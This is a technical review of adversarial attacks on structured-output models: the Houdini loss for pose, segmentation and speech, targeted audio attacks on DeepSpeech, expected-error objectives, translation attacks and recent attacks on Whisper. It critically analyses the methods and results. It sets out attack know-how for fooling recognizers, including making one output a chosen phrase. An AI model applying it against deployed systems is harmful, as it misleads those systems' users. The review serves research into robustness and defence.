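Houdini is this expression with the distance set to 1. It avoids the probit loss's hundreds of decodings by using only two outputs and fixing the amount of noise in advance.

### At least half the task loss

When $\tilde y$ is the decoder's own output, its score is at least as high as that of the true output, so the probability is at least one half. Therefore

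$$\tfrac12\,\ell(\hat y,y) \;\le\; L_H \;\le\; \ell(\hat y,y).$$

Cisse and colleagues state the right-hand inequality, which makes Houdini a lower bound on the task loss. They add that the two become equal as the score of the wrong output grows without limit. The left-hand inequality is useful too. Suppose an attacker could find the input $x_H$ with the highest Houdini loss in the whole budget, and let $x^*$ be the input with the highest task loss. Then

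$$\ell(x_H)\;\ge\; L_H(x_H)\;\ge\; L_H(x^*)\;\ge\;\tfrac12\,\ell(x^*),$$

so a perfect search would always find at least half of the worst possible damage. Cross-entropy offers no such guarantee.

In the earlier "turn left at the bridge" example, the true sentence scores 1.0 under perturbation Q and "burn lift that a fridge" scores 1.1. The gap is $-0.1$, so the probability is $\Phi(0.1)=0.540$. The word error rate is 1, so the Houdini loss is also 0.540. The last column of the table uses "burn lift that a fridge" as $\tilde y$ whatever the decoder outputs.

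| Perturbation | Decoder's output | Word error rate | Houdini, $\tilde y$ = decoder's output | Houdini, $\tilde y$ = "burn…" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | "…ridge" | 0.2 | 0.200 | 0.159 |
| Q | "burn…" | 1.0 | 0.540 | 0.540 |
| R | "…bridge" (correct) | 0 | 0 | 0.460 |
| S | "…ridge" | 0.2 | 0.108 | 0.159 |

With the decoder's own output, Houdini ranks the highly damaging Q first and the harmless R last. None of the other three losses (the hinge loss, the ramp loss and the ramp loss's lower-bounding variant) does both.

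Finding perturbations is harder than ranking them, because Houdini as defined has a zero gradient on a correctly decoded input, as does any lower bound that never goes below zero. Most attacks therefore could not take a first step. Cisse and colleagues avoid this in untargeted attacks by letting the attacker use any alternative output, such as the one with the second-highest score.

This change fixes the search, but the bound no longer holds. Under R the recognizer makes no mistake, yet the loss with "burn lift that a fridge" as the alternative is 0.460. An attacker maximizing this loss would prefer R to P and S, even though P and S each cause an error. A high value now means that a bad output scores close to or above the true output, but the decoder may still return something else.

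The decoder's own output is still a poor guide after the first error has appeared. Under S, the gradient raises the score of "turn left at the ridge" and lowers that of the true sentence. Following it leads toward P, where the model is more confident in the same one-word error. The gradient doesn't push toward "burn lift that a fridge", because the loss's derivative with respect to that sentence's score is zero.

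### Where the metric acts

The task loss enters the gradient only through the positive number $a$, which multiplies the whole vector. Taking the sign of the gradient removes $a$, as does dividing the gradient by its length. An attack on a single whole output therefore takes the same step whether the task loss is 0.2 or 1, or if the attacker replaces the task loss with a constant.

The metric can still matter in two ways. It may guide the choice of $\tilde y$, which sets the direction of the step. It can also act through weights when the attacker adds up a separate Houdini loss for each part $j$ of the output:

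$$\nabla_x L_H = \sum_j a_j\,\big[\nabla_x g_j(x,\tilde y_j)-\nabla_x g_j(x,y_j)\big].$$

Here the numbers $a_j$ no longer cancel. Parts with a larger task loss count for more, and the bell curve gives more weight to parts whose two scores are nearly equal than to parts where one score is clearly higher. Later attacks on segmentation deliberately weight pixels because, as Croce and colleagues point out, plain cross-entropy keeps optimizing pixels that are already misclassified.

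The bell curve's factor $e^{-\delta^2/2}$ shrinks quickly as the gap grows, from 0.61 at a gap of 1 to about 0.000004 at 5 and about $10^{-22}$ at 10. Normalizing the step compensates for this at first, but a computer working in single precision rounds the factor to zero at a gap of about 14, which leaves the attack with no direction to follow. Cisse and colleagues expect the gap to be small in a trained network, which would keep the factor near 1. But the models a tester most wants to attack are those that are confidently right, and their gaps are large.

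How serious this is depends on what the scores are. If they are probabilities, the gap lies between $-1$ and 1 and the factor never falls below 0.61. But then $\Phi$ never exceeds 0.84, so the loss cannot approach the task loss as the paper claims. Wiyatno and colleagues read the scores for pose and segmentation as products of the probabilities of all the parts. For a label map of 100,000 pixels at 99% confidence, that product is about $10^{-436}$, too small to represent even in double precision. Log-probabilities avoid this, but their gaps over a whole output can be in the hundreds. One reviewer asked Cisse and colleagues what they meant by "score" and called the notation confusing and in places contradictory.

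### Pose: from 89.4 to 0.57

In the pose experiment the metric does shape the attack. The network produces one heat map per joint, and the decoder places the joint at the map's highest point. Cisse and colleagues chose as $\tilde y$ the highest-scoring position outside the circle in which PCKh counts the joint as found:

$$\tilde y = \arg\max_{y':\,\|p'-p\|>\alpha h} g_\theta(x,y'),$$

where $p$ is the true position, $p'$ the alternative one and $\alpha h$ the circle's radius, half the head size. The attack has a direction from the first step, even on a joint that the model has placed perfectly, and the direction leads toward the easiest mistake that the metric counts. The factor $\ell$ adds nothing further, because every alternative lies outside the circle and so has the same task loss.

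The researchers attacked a stacked hourglass network, then a leading pose estimator, on 3,000 validation images from MPII, a standard set of photographs of people. They compared Houdini with an attack that maximizes squared error, the network's training loss. After 100 steps, each with a fixed length of 0.1, the percentage of correct keypoints had fallen from 89.4 to 0.57 with Houdini and to 24.12 with squared error. A tester who used only the training loss would have concluded that the model could still find about a quarter of the joints under attack.

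In the first version of the paper, Cisse and colleagues write that squared error did not reach a similar level of success even after 300 steps.

A small example suggests why. Suppose the ideal heat map is 1 at the joint and 0 elsewhere, and the network reproduces it exactly. Raising the peak from 1 to 2 gives a squared error of 1 and leaves the predicted joint where it was. Lowering the peak to 0.4 and raising a distant pixel to 0.5 moves the predicted joint but gives a squared error of only $0.36+0.25=0.61$. An attacker who maximizes squared error would therefore choose the harmless change.

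The first version also contains a table, dropped from the conference paper, on how visible the changes were. It measures perceptibility as the root-mean-square change per pixel, so lower values are better for the attacker.

| Pose attack | At 50% correct keypoints | At convergence or 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, squared error | 0.0048 | 0.0093 |
| Untargeted, Houdini | 0.0037 | 0.0048 |
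| Targeted, squared error | 0.0050 | 0.0089 |
| Targeted, Houdini | 0.0049 | 0.0079 |

With Houdini, an untargeted attack run to convergence needed a change about half as large as with squared error, but a targeted attack stopped halfway needed one almost as large. In the targeted experiment, the attacker takes two images and makes the network report each person's pose for the other image. This worked even when one person was standing and the other was lying down, though some of the printed examples took 1,000 steps.

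The errors often looked natural. The network swapped left and right limbs, placed joints imprecisely or combined the joints of several people, so a pose that scored zero could still look plausible. PCKh gives a joint on the far side of the picture the same zero as one just outside the circle, so an attack aimed at the metric gains nothing by moving a joint farther than that.

*Vision-Based Human Pose Estimation via Deep Learning*, a 2023 survey, still cites the fall from 89.4 to 0.57 as evidence that pose networks are fragile, but omits the 24.12 needed to interpret it here. In *On the Robustness of Human Pose Estimation*, Shah, Jain and colleagues (2019) tested a wider range of pose networks and found that they were relatively robust compared with classifiers and segmentation models, and that single-step attacks were surprisingly weak. Both findings can hold, since Houdini's result took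 a hundred steps and had no fixed perturbation budget. Shah and colleagues also observe that the Houdini paper didn't analyze pose attacks in any depth.

### Segmentation: smaller gains

For segmentation, Cisse and colleagues attacked Dilation10, a network trained to label street scenes, on the validation images of the Cityscapes dataset. They compared Houdini with the negative log-likelihood (NLL), the cross-entropy summed over pixels. They recorded how perceptible the change was when mIoU had fallen by half, and again at convergence or after 300 steps, rather than measuring mIoU at a fixed budget.

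| Segmentation attack | At half the original mIoU | At convergence or 300 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Untargeted, NLL | 0.0037 | 0.0117 |
| Untargeted, Houdini | 0.0026 | 0.0095 |
| Targeted, NLL | 0.0074 | 0.0389 |
| Targeted, Houdini | 0.0054 | 0.0392 |

At half mIoU, Houdini's changes were smaller than those of the training loss (NLL), by about 30% in the untargeted attack and 27% in the targeted one. At convergence, they were 19% smaller in the untargeted attack and very slightly larger in the targeted one. Structural similarity, a measure meant to follow human vision, on which identical images score 1, differed very little throughout. In the untargeted attack at half mIoU, it was 0.9995 for Houdini and 0.9989 for NLL. The table gives no mIoU at convergence, so it doesn't show which attack does more damage in the end.

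If all these numbers are on a scale from 0 (black) to 1 (white), the untargeted attacks halved mIoU while changing brightness by less than one level out of 255 on average. Both losses were therefore very effective, and both produced faint patterns. In another demonstration, an attack made the network label an ordinary street photograph with a region shaped like a minion, the cartoon character.

The 30% is hard to attribute to mIoU. The mIoU of a whole label map is a single number, so it cancels in the normalized step used in the pose experiment and apparently reused in the segmentation experiments. The remaining explanation is the choice of $\tilde y$, but the paper gives no rule for choosing it in segmentation, and the obvious choices work badly.

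Suppose the score of a label map is the sum of its pixels' log-probabilities. If $\tilde y$ is the decoder's own output, then

$$g(\tilde y)-g(y)=\sum_i \big[\log p_{i,\hat y_i}-\log p_{i,y_i}\big],$$

where $p_{i,s}$ is the probability of class $s$ at pixel $i$. Every correctly labeled pixel contributes zero, since $\hat y_i=y_i$ there. The attack would take its whole direction from pixels that are already wrong, which is the fault of cross-entropy in an extreme form.

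Using the output with the second-highest score works no better. When pixels are scored separately, the second-best label map differs from the best one only at the pixel where the top two classes have the closest scores. To change a large region, an attacker needs a label map that is wrong nearly everywhere, such as one that gives each pixel its highest-scoring wrong class. That would be a sensible attack, but the attacker can choose that map without using mIoU.

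Other researchers nevertheless used Houdini as a ready-made segmentation attack. *Characterizing Adversarial Examples Based on Spatial Consistency Information for Semantic Segmentation* (Xiao et al., 2018) used it to produce targeted examples on Cityscapes and on BDD100K, a larger set of driving scenes, to study how to detect attacks.

### Speech: the largest gains and a fixed phrase

The speech recognizer resembled DeepSpeech 2, a neural network that turns a recording into text without separately built components. Its input is a spectrogram, which records the energy of the sound at each moment and frequency. Cisse and colleagues attacked it on the 2,620 recordings of the clean test set of LibriSpeech, a collection of read speech. Without an attack, it got 12% of words and 1.5% of characters wrong. The rival attack maximized the CTC loss used in training. The conference paper gives these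 error rates, in percent:

| Budget $\epsilon$ | Word errors, CTC | Word errors, Houdini | Character errors, CTC | Character errors, Houdini |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 20 | 46.5 | 2.5 | 4.5 |
| 0.1 | 29.8 | 66.5 | 4 | 6.5 |
| 0.2 | 51 | 85.4 | 6.9 | 9.2 |
| 0.3 | 68 | 96.1 | 9.3 | 12 |

Houdini did more damage than the CTC attack at every budget, and its advantage was greatest at small ones. At a budget of 0.05, it caused 2.3 times as many word errors. It added 34.5 points to the recognizer's normal word error rate, while CTC added 8. Houdini at a budget of 0.1 did about as much damage as CTC at 0.3.

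The absolute rates should be treated with some caution. An English word and the space after it take up five or six characters, so a character error rate of 12% means about two character errors for every three words. Those errors can make 96% of words wrong only if roughly half of them involve spaces, where one wrong character damages two words. In the example printed in the paper, the recognizer turned "a great saint saint francis xavier" into "i great sinkt shink t frimsuss avir", which by direct count has a word error rate of 100% and a character error rate of about 38%. The comparison between the two attacks still holds, since both were measured the same way.

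The attack used the phrase "Forty Two", a reference to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*, as $\tilde y$ for every recording. If a true transcript has at least two words and contains neither "forty" nor "two", changing it into that phrase takes as many edits as the transcript has words, so the task loss is exactly 1. Word error rate therefore had the same value for nearly every recording, and the sign step would have removed it in any case. As a result, word error rate did not guide the attack, even though this attack produced the largest gains in word error rate.

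What did produce them? If the scores are log-probabilities, the two attacks follow these directions:

$$\text{CTC: } -\nabla_x \log p(y), \qquad \text{Houdini: } \nabla_x \log p(\text{"forty two"})-\nabla_x \log p(y).$$

Houdini also pushes the output toward one particular wrong transcript. This agrees with a later finding by Robey and colleagues that, for classifiers, comparing the true class with a specific wrong class also beat cross-entropy, though by much less.

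Even so, the paper leaves the scale of the scores unclear. It describes the score of a transcript as a sum over all the paths that produce it, which suggests a probability. But the probability of "forty two" as the transcript of an unrelated sentence is negligible, and so is its gradient. That leaves $-\nabla_x p(y)$, which has the same sign everywhere as the CTC direction, so the two attacks would have taken the same steps. With log-probabilities the directions differ, but for a long recording the gap between the two scores would be large enough to make the bell-curve factor vanish. The scores must have been on some intermediate scale, or the program must have handled the factor differently from the formula. A third attack that only raised the probability of "forty two" would have been a useful control.

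### Whether people could hear it

About 100 people took an ABX test, which measured whether listeners could hear the changes. In each trial, a listener heard an original and an attacked recording in some order, then one of them again, and had to say which one was repeated. The test covered 100 attacked recordings, each judged by at least nine people. Listeners were right 53.73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and Cisse and colleagues conclude that the difference is not statistically significant.

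The paper names no statistical test, and its conclusion is less secure than it sounds. Since 53.73% cannot be a share of 100 recordings, it must be a share of judgments or an average over them. With 900 independent judgments, guessing would produce 450 correct answers on average, with a standard deviation of 15. The observed rate corresponds to about 484 correct answers, which is more than two standard deviations higher. A gap that large would occur by chance about one time in 40. The evidence is weaker than this suggests, because each listener gave several judgments and they were therefore not fully independent. In any case, the effect is small, and most listeners were close to guessing.

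The budget matters more, because the paper reports no listening test for the one that produced 96.1%. The 53.73% figure appears again in a comparison at $\epsilon=0.05$, so it probably describes the smallest budget, at which Houdini caused a word error rate of 46.5%. A reviewer who listened to the audio files also heard a buzz and suspected the conversion from spectrograms back to audio. If the original recordings went through the same conversion, the buzz may have made the two versions harder to tell apart. *SoK* (2020), a survey of attacks on speech systems, adds that listening studies in this field, including Houdini's, leave out factors such as age, first language and hearing range.

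### Chosen sentences and Google Voice

Targeted attacks on speech went poorly. Cisse and colleagues altered each recording repeatedly, starting each round from the previous result, to push the recognizer toward a chosen sentence. When the target was "a green thank saint frenzier", the recognizer came close with "a green thanked saint fredstus savia". In the other printed example, the output shared only the words "am", "right" and "to" with an eight-word target. When the target sounded unlike the original, the attack produced a wrong transcript but not the chosen one. Cisse and colleagues acknowledge that targeted attacks are much harder on speech than on images.

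The difficulty came more from this attack than from speech recognition. In *Audio Adversarial Examples*, Carlini and Wagner (2018) called Houdini the best targeted attack on speech so far, but said it was limited to phrases that sound alike. Within a year of the Houdini paper, they could make a different recognizer return any phrase they chose, with 100% success, by lowering the CTC training loss for that phrase for up to 5,000 steps. So the training loss was good enough for targeted attacks if the search ran long enough.

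Finally, Cisse and colleagues played attacked recordings to an Android phone running Google Voice, whose gradients they could not see. They print two examples. In one, a sentence beginning "Her bearing was graceful and animated", the phone transcribed the original almost correctly and the attacked version as "Mary was grateful then admitted". Counting the errors in the printed transcripts gives word error rates of 12% and 20% for the two originals, and 65% and 80% for the attacked versions.

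From this they conclude that adversarial examples for speech, like those for images, transfer between models. Two examples cannot support a general claim, and the paper reports neither a success rate nor a control with random noise of the same size. *SoK*, which drew on correspondence with the designers of each attack, lists Houdini's transfer to other systems as untested and unlikely to work.

That entry may refer to targeted transfer, which is harder because the second system must return the attacker's exact words. Abdullah, Karlekar and colleagues, in *Demystifying Limited Adversarial Transferability in Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, measured a targeted transfer rate of 0% on DeepSpeech, and 42% between very small recognizers that knew only nine spoken digits. But *Transferable Adversarial Perturbations between Self-Supervised Speech Recognition Models* found that newer recognizers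 that learn first from unlabeled audio are open to such attacks. Yet Jin, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Boosting the Transferability of Audio Adversarial Examples with Acoustic Representation Optimization*, write that most audio attacks fail to transfer. In the Google Voice examples, any wrong transcript counted as a success, so these results neither confirm nor refute them.

### What the reviewers doubted

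The two published reviews of Cisse and colleagues' paper rate it just above the acceptance threshold. One reviewer concluded from the image tables that Houdini and the training loss perform similarly. The other found Houdini's advantage clear for speech but saw no large difference for images.

The conference paper largely resolves the doubt for untargeted pose attacks. Its figures of 0.57 and 24.12 after the same number of steps show a large difference in the metric itself, which the first version's table of perceptibility had partly hidden. The doubt remains for segmentation, where the table is the same in both versions and the gain is moderate at half mIoU and absent for targeted attacks at convergence. The tables also omit variation between images or repeated runs, so the smallest differences may be due to chance.

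One reviewer also asked whether Houdini's main advantage over the probit loss is computing time. The conference paper adds a comparison on speech at $\epsilon=0.05$, in which the probit attack averaged over 20 noisy copies of the network and so took 20 times as much computation. The probit attack was stronger by the metric, with a character error rate of 5.97% against 4.50% for Houdini. But listeners could identify all of its recordings, which Cisse and colleagues attribute to white noise that the random weights seem to introduce. The experiment shows that Houdini takes less computation and is much harder to hear than this version of the probit attack. It doesn't show how a well-averaged probit attack would perform, because by Cisse and colleagues' own account a stable gradient takes hundreds or thousands of copies.

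The experiments also don't compare Houdini with a plain margin, $g(\tilde y)-g(y)$, using the same alternative output. For a single whole output, sign or normalized gradient steps on the margin would be the same as Houdini's wherever Houdini's gradient hasn't vanished. The margin would work as well without the normal distribution or the task loss if the attacker knew which wrong output to aim for.

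## 2018 to 2026: attacks on transcripts and translations

A margin attack needs a wrong output to aim at. A pixel has at most a few dozen wrong classes, but a ten-word sentence has too many wrong transcripts to list. The words in a sentence also depend on one another. Most current translation systems and many speech recognizers are autoregressive, meaning they write one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and use the tokens already written to choose the next. An early mistake therefore changes the input to every later choice and may make the rest of the sentence wrong too.

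The usual training loss for such models leaves this out. For a true transcript $y_1,\dots,y_T$, whose last token marks the end of the text, it is

$$L=-\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p(y_t\mid y_1,\dots,y_{t-1},x).$$

Each term in $L$ is calculated as if the model had written all the earlier tokens correctly, because builders feed it the true transcript during training. An attacker who maximizes $L$ makes each true token unlikely after a correct beginning, but $L$ doesn't depend on what the model writes after its own first mistake. Extra words hardly affect $L$ either, because if the model fails to stop, only the term for the end marker grows, and by the same amount whether one extra word follows or a hundred.

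Evaluators, however, score the finished text. Word error rate counts edits. Translation researchers mostly use BLEU, which measures how many of the output's runs of one, two, three and four words also occur in a reference translation, takes the geometric mean of the four shares, and penalizes outputs that are too short. Suppose the reference is "turn left at the bridge". The outputs "turn left at the ridge" and "turn left near the bridge" each have one wrong word and a word error rate of 20%. The first has a BLEU score of 0.67, but the second has a score of 0 because its wrong word is in the middle and breaks every run of three. Evaluators usually avoid such zeros by pooling the counts over a whole test set, but how much an error lowers the score still depends on its position and on nearby errors.

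### Aiming at a chosen sentence

Carlini and Wagner let the attacker name the output. In their 2018 attack on the DeepSpeech recognizer, the attacker picks a phrase $t$, and only an exact match counts as success. They would have liked to find the quietest change that makes the decoder return $t$, but that condition is as flat as any other measure of decoded text. So they used the CTC loss of the chosen phrase instead:

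$$\min_\delta\; \|\delta\|_2^2 + c\cdot\big[-\log p(t\mid x+\delta)\big] \quad\text{subject to}\quad 20\log_{10}\frac{\max_i|\delta_i|}{\max_i|x_i|}\le\tau .$$

The constant $c$ sets how much success matters compared with quietness. The constraint caps the peak of the change at $\tau$ decibels relative to the peak of the recording. Each time the attack succeeds, it lowers $\tau$ and continues, until it can't find a quieter solution.

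Carlini and Wagner took 100 recordings from Common Voice, a public speech collection, and for each one chose ten wrong phrases at random as target transcripts. The attack succeeded for every pair of recording and phrase. The mean distortion was −31 dB, meaning the change peaked at about 3% of the recording's peak. They compare this to the difference in loudness between a quiet room and a person talking. The 95% interval was wide, however, running from −45 dB to −15 dB, and at −15 dB the change reaches 18% of the recording's peak.

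Houdini's targeted attacks, by contrast, had worked only for phrases that sounded like the original. One reason for the difference is that a targeted attacker lowers a loss, just as a learner does, and so can use an upper bound on the error. If the target phrase $t$ has probability $p(t)$ above one half, no other phrase can be likelier, so an exact decoder must return $t$. A CTC loss below $\log 2\approx 0.69$ therefore guarantees success. DeepSpeech returned the target at much higher losses. In an example that Carlini and Wagner plot, it did so once the loss fell below 10, when the phrase's probability was only about 0.00005, because the rest of the probability was spread over a huge number of other phrases. This makes raising the CTC loss of the true sentence less reliable as an untargeted attack, since a recognizer may still return a sentence whose loss is 10.

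The gradient of $-\log p(t)$ also lacks Houdini's bell-curve factor, which can vanish at the start of an attack toward an unrelated phrase. Carlini and Wagner also ran a long search and changed the waveform directly. They found that one long step in the gradient-sign direction lowers the loss quickly at first and then stops helping. Neither paper tests both attacks on the same recognizer, so it is unknown how much each difference contributed.

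The CTC loss was good enough for success but wasteful of the budget. If the chosen phrase is "ABCD" and the recognizer already returns "ABCX", lowering the CTC loss still makes the "A" more like an "A". Carlini and Wagner therefore took the solution from the CTC attack, noted which character it assigned to each frame of audio, and started a second search from there with a margin loss for each frame:

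$$\ell_i=\max\Big(\max_{s\ne t_i} f_{i,s}-f_{i,t_i},\;0\Big),$$

where $f_{i,s}$ is the network's output for character $s$ at frame $i$. (The paper prints the two terms in the opposite order, but its explanation requires this one.) A frame that already gives the right character contributes nothing. The mean distortion fell to −38 dB, less than half the previous amplitude. Some of this gain may come from the second round of searching, or from the separate weight that each frame received.

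The drawback of the new loss is that it assumes a greedy decoder, which takes the most likely character at every frame. With beam search, which compares many whole alignments, the altered recordings often produced a transcript close, but not identical, to the chosen phrase. An attack fitted closely to one decoder may therefore fail against another.

### Maximizing the expected number of errors

An attacker who only wants many errors has no particular phrase in mind. Unlike the decoder's output, the probabilities $p(y'\mid x)$ behind it change smoothly with the input. The attacker can therefore maximize the average task loss of a transcript drawn at random from them:

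$$J(x)=\sum_{y'}p(y'\mid x)\,\ell(y',y).$$

The task loss compares two fixed texts and doesn't depend on $x$, so only the probabilities need differentiating. Since $\nabla p = p\,\nabla\log p$,

$$\nabla_x J=\sum_{y'}\ell(y',y)\,\nabla_x p(y'\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim p}\big[\ell(y',y)\,\nabla_x\log p(y'\mid x)\big].$$

This is the score-function gradient. A program estimates it by sampling transcripts, scoring each one with the ordinary metric, and averaging. Prabhavalkar, Sainath and colleagues (2017) used the same formula to train a recognizer in *Minimum Word Error Rate Training for Attention-based Sequence-to-Sequence Models*. They differentiated with respect to the weights and lowered the average score.

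Suppose a recognizer considers only three transcripts and converts their scores into probabilities with a softmax. The last two columns give the derivative of each objective with respect to each transcript's score, so a positive number means that raising that score helps the attack.

| Transcript | Probability | Word error rate | Cross-entropy | Expected word error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "turn left at the bridge" (true) | 0.7 | 0 | −0.300 | −0.098 |
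| "turn left at the ridge" | 0.2 | 0.2 | +0.200 | +0.012 |
| "burn lift that a fridge" | 0.1 | 1 | +0.100 | +0.086 |

The expected word error rate here is $0.2\times0.2+0.1\times1=0.14$, and each entry in the last column is the transcript's probability times the difference between its own error rate and 0.14. Cross-entropy pushes the near miss twice as hard as the ruined sentence because the near miss is twice as likely. The expected error rate pushes the ruined sentence about seven times as hard as the near miss. The metric therefore changes the direction of the attack here, whereas in Houdini's attack on a single transcript it only changed a factor that normalization removes.

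Sampling makes the gradient estimate noisy. Seven draws in ten give the true transcript, which contributes nothing because its task loss is zero. One draw in ten gives "burn lift that a fridge" and pushes that transcript's score by 0.9, ten times the correct average. In this example, an attacker needs about 700 draws to reduce the typical error of the estimate to a tenth of the gradient's length.

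Subtracting a constant $b$ from the task loss helps. The probabilities always sum to one, so the average of $\nabla\log p$ is zero and the subtraction leaves the expected gradient unchanged:

$$\nabla_x J=\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim p}\big[(\ell(y',y)-b)\,\nabla_x\log p(y'\mid x)\big].$$

Setting this baseline to 0.14 cuts the variance by a third, and about 500 draws are then enough. Prabhavalkar and colleagues use the average number of errors in the sample as the baseline and call it important for stable training. A baseline also makes draws of the true transcript useful, because each one now contributes $-b\,\nabla\log p(y)$, a step that raises cross-entropy.

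However, if every sampled transcript is correct, the average number of errors and the estimate are both zero. When the recognizer gives the true transcript a probability of 0.999, this happens in 37% of batches of a thousand samples. Sampling therefore works worst when the recognizer is confident and correct, as it is at the start of most attacks. An attacker could start with cross-entropy and switch objectives once errors appear.

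Even with more draws, the average error rate over transcripts isn't the error rate of the transcript that the decoder returns. Suppose one perturbation leaves the true sentence at probability 0.4 and spreads the remaining 0.6 over sixty nonsense transcripts. The expected word error rate is about 0.6, but the decoder still returns the true sentence. Another perturbation raises "turn left at the ridge" to 0.6. The decoder then makes an error, but the expected rate is only 0.12. An attacker maximizing the expected rate would choose the first perturbation, even though it causes no error.

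When Prabhavalkar and colleagues trained speech recognizers using sampled transcripts, the expected number of word errors on held-out speech fell by about half, but the word error rate under beam search got worse. They suspect that sampling includes unlikely transcripts that beam search never considers. The word error rate improved when they instead used the most likely transcripts found by beam search, and four transcripts were enough. On Google voice-search recordings, one model's word error rate fell from 8.1% to 7.5% and another's from 7.2% to 6.9%. An attacker could also use such a list, but if the recognizer is confident, the list may contain only transcripts that are almost correct.

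### Translation and the meaning of the source

Text can't be changed by arbitrarily small amounts, so an attacker on a translation system has to replace words or letters. The replacement may change what the correct translation is. *On Evaluation of Adversarial Perturbations for Sequence-to-Sequence Models* (Michel, Li and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of changing "he's very adversarial" to "he's very friendly". A good translation of the new sentence will score badly against the old reference, even though the system made no mistake.

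They propose reporting two numbers. Source similarity $s_{src}$ measures how much of the original meaning the altered sentence keeps. The relative loss in output quality compares the translation before the attack, $y_M$, with the translation after it, $\hat y_M$, both scored against the reference $y$:

$$d_{tgt}=\frac{s(y,y_M)-s(y,\hat y_M)}{s(y,y_M)},$$

or zero if the translation improved. An attack succeeds when $s_{src}+d_{tgt}>1$, which means that it destroyed more of the output than of the input.

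Human judges would be the best source of such scores, but they are slow and expensive. Michel and colleagues therefore compared three automatic measures with people's ratings of 900 pairs of French source sentences and 1,200 pairs of English translations. The measure that correlated best with the ratings was chrF, which compares runs of characters instead of words. Its correlation was 0.59 for French and 0.50 for English, compared with 0.42 and 0.36 for BLEU.

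Their own attack uses gradients to pick the word replacement that most increases

$$\sum_t \log\big(1-p(y_t\mid \hat x,y_1,\dots,y_{t-1})\big).$$

This sum still assumes that the preceding tokens are correct at every position, but it reverses the weighting of cross-entropy. The derivative of each term with respect to the true token's score is $-p$, so the attack gives the most weight to tokens that the model still gets right.

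The attacks replaced up to three words per sentence under three rules. The results below are percentages for a French-to-English system that processes whole words.

| Allowed replacement | Source similarity | Loss in output quality | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any word | 74.3 | 25.6 | 99.9 |
| One of the ten most similar words | 77.6 | 15.2 | 92.8 |
| The same word with letters swapped | 86.6 | 23.6 | 110.2 |

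The unrestricted attack damaged the translation most, but it damaged the source about as much. Only letter swaps scored above 100 for every language and model tested. Part of their lead may come from the measure, which compares runs of characters, because swapping two letters leaves most runs intact. For Czech and German, the similar-word attack had higher source similarity than letter swaps under METEOR, another automatic measure.

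The difference between letter swaps and unrestricted replacements also matters for defense. Training a system entirely on sentences with swapped letters reduced its loss of output quality under the letter-swap attack from 23.6% to 15.7%, and it translated clean text as well as before. Training on unrestricted replacements made the system slightly more vulnerable to letter swaps and worse on clean text, probably because many of the training sentences no longer matched their translations.

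### BLEU as a reward

Michel and colleagues' attacks all work by increasing a differentiable loss, whatever measure the paper reports. In *A Reinforced Generation of Adversarial Examples for Neural Machine Translation*, Zou, Huang and colleagues (2019) made the drop in BLEU the goal. They trained a separate network, the agent, which goes through a source sentence left to right and decides at each token whether to replace it with a similar one. When it reaches the end, the victim system translates the altered sentence, and the agent receives the relative drop in BLEU as a reward.

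The gradient is again a score-function gradient, but the random choices are now the agent's edits rather than the victim's outputs. The program multiplies the reward by the gradient of the log-probability of those edits with respect to the agent's weights. This requires neither a gradient from the victim nor a differentiable metric. The agent's second output, the critic, predicts the coming reward and serves as the baseline. To discourage edits that change the meaning, the agent receives a small reward at each step where another network classifies the altered source as still matching the original translation.

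The agent lowered BLEU by 4 to 13 points on seven systems translating from Chinese to English and from English to German and French. A gradient search in the style of Michel and colleagues, set to change a fifth of the tokens, lowered it about as much. Relative to how much of the source each attack changed, the agent did more damage on four systems and the gradient search on three. The agent's clearest advantage was in preserving meaning, since people rated its sentences as closer in meaning to the originals on six of the seven systems. The comparison can't isolate the effect of using BLEU, because the two attacks also differ in how they search and which words they may use.

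The agent was probably far from the best possible attacker, and a poor search limits the benefit of targeting the right metric. Zou and colleagues also let agents attack a type of system they hadn't trained on. In three of six cases, the outside agent lowered BLEU more than the agent trained on that system, once by 8.2 points instead of 4.1. The outside agent may have changed more words, but a thorough search for the lowest BLEU shouldn't do worse than an agent trained on another system.

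Zou and colleagues' comparison with random noise shows that maximizing an automatic score can favor gibberish. Their score divides the relative drop in BLEU by the amount of change in the source, so a ratio above 1 corresponds to success in Michel and colleagues' sense. On one Chinese-to-English system, random noise scored 2.58 and the agent only 0.95, but people rated the noisy sentences 1.39 out of 5 for preserved meaning and the agent's sentences 3.73.

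### Attacks on current speech recognizers

Attacks on speech recognition have mostly used the training loss as their objective. *Sequential Randomized Smoothing for Adversarially Robust Speech Recognition* (2021) describes the standard untargeted attack as 50 steps of PGD on the loss, with a budget set by the signal-to-noise ratio, $20\log_{10}(\|x\|_2/\|\delta\|_2)$. In *TransferBreaker*, Nafez, Mahdavi and colleagues (2026) use much the same objective on recent models, including two versions of Whisper, which is autoregressive, and two recognizers trained with CTC. They maximize the loss each model was trained with, either cross-entropy or CTC, and report word and character error rates.

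In Nafez and colleagues' study, the attacker sees only a public model and attacks a private version that a company has trained further on its own data. At a signal-to-noise ratio of at least 27 dB, the attack raised the private models' average word error rate from 16.4% to 92.6%. Standard adversarial training reduced it to 42.8%, and their defense reduced it to 27.8%. The 27.8% figure holds only for an attacker limited to the public model. With full access to the defended model, the same kind of attack caused error rates between 54.5% and 61.0% in the four cases they tested, and these rates are lower bounds on the worst case.

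Under attack, Whisper tends to repeat itself or produce fluent text unrelated to the audio. In one example, a Portuguese sentence about a late train became a subtitle credit followed by thanks for watching. CTC models make local errors and break words into pieces, as when the Polish "zbiory byty obfite" became "z biory ble o bfte". By direct count, the invented subtitle has a word error rate of 100%. The broken Polish phrase has a word error rate of 167%, although its character error rate is only 33% and a reader could still guess much of it. An attack that maximized word error rate might therefore break words apart rather than replace a sentence with a convincing false one.

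Liao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Waveform Robustness*, also lower the probability of the true transcript, but their attack searches over features that describe the recording's sounds. One network extracts these features from the recording, and a vocoder, a network that generates speech, turns the changed features back into audio. They report word error rates for English and character error rates for Chinese. The table shows some of their English results, in percent. They built every attack on the undefended Whisper-small and then played the altered recordings to the defended versions.

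| Attack | No defense | Adversarial training | Audio purification |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4.8 | 5.7 | 6.2 |
| PGD | 61.1 | 8.7 | 8.4 |
| VMI-FGSM, a stronger gradient attack | 78.8 | 30.3 | 42.4 |
| Muting Whisper | 99.5 | 6.1 | 6.8 |
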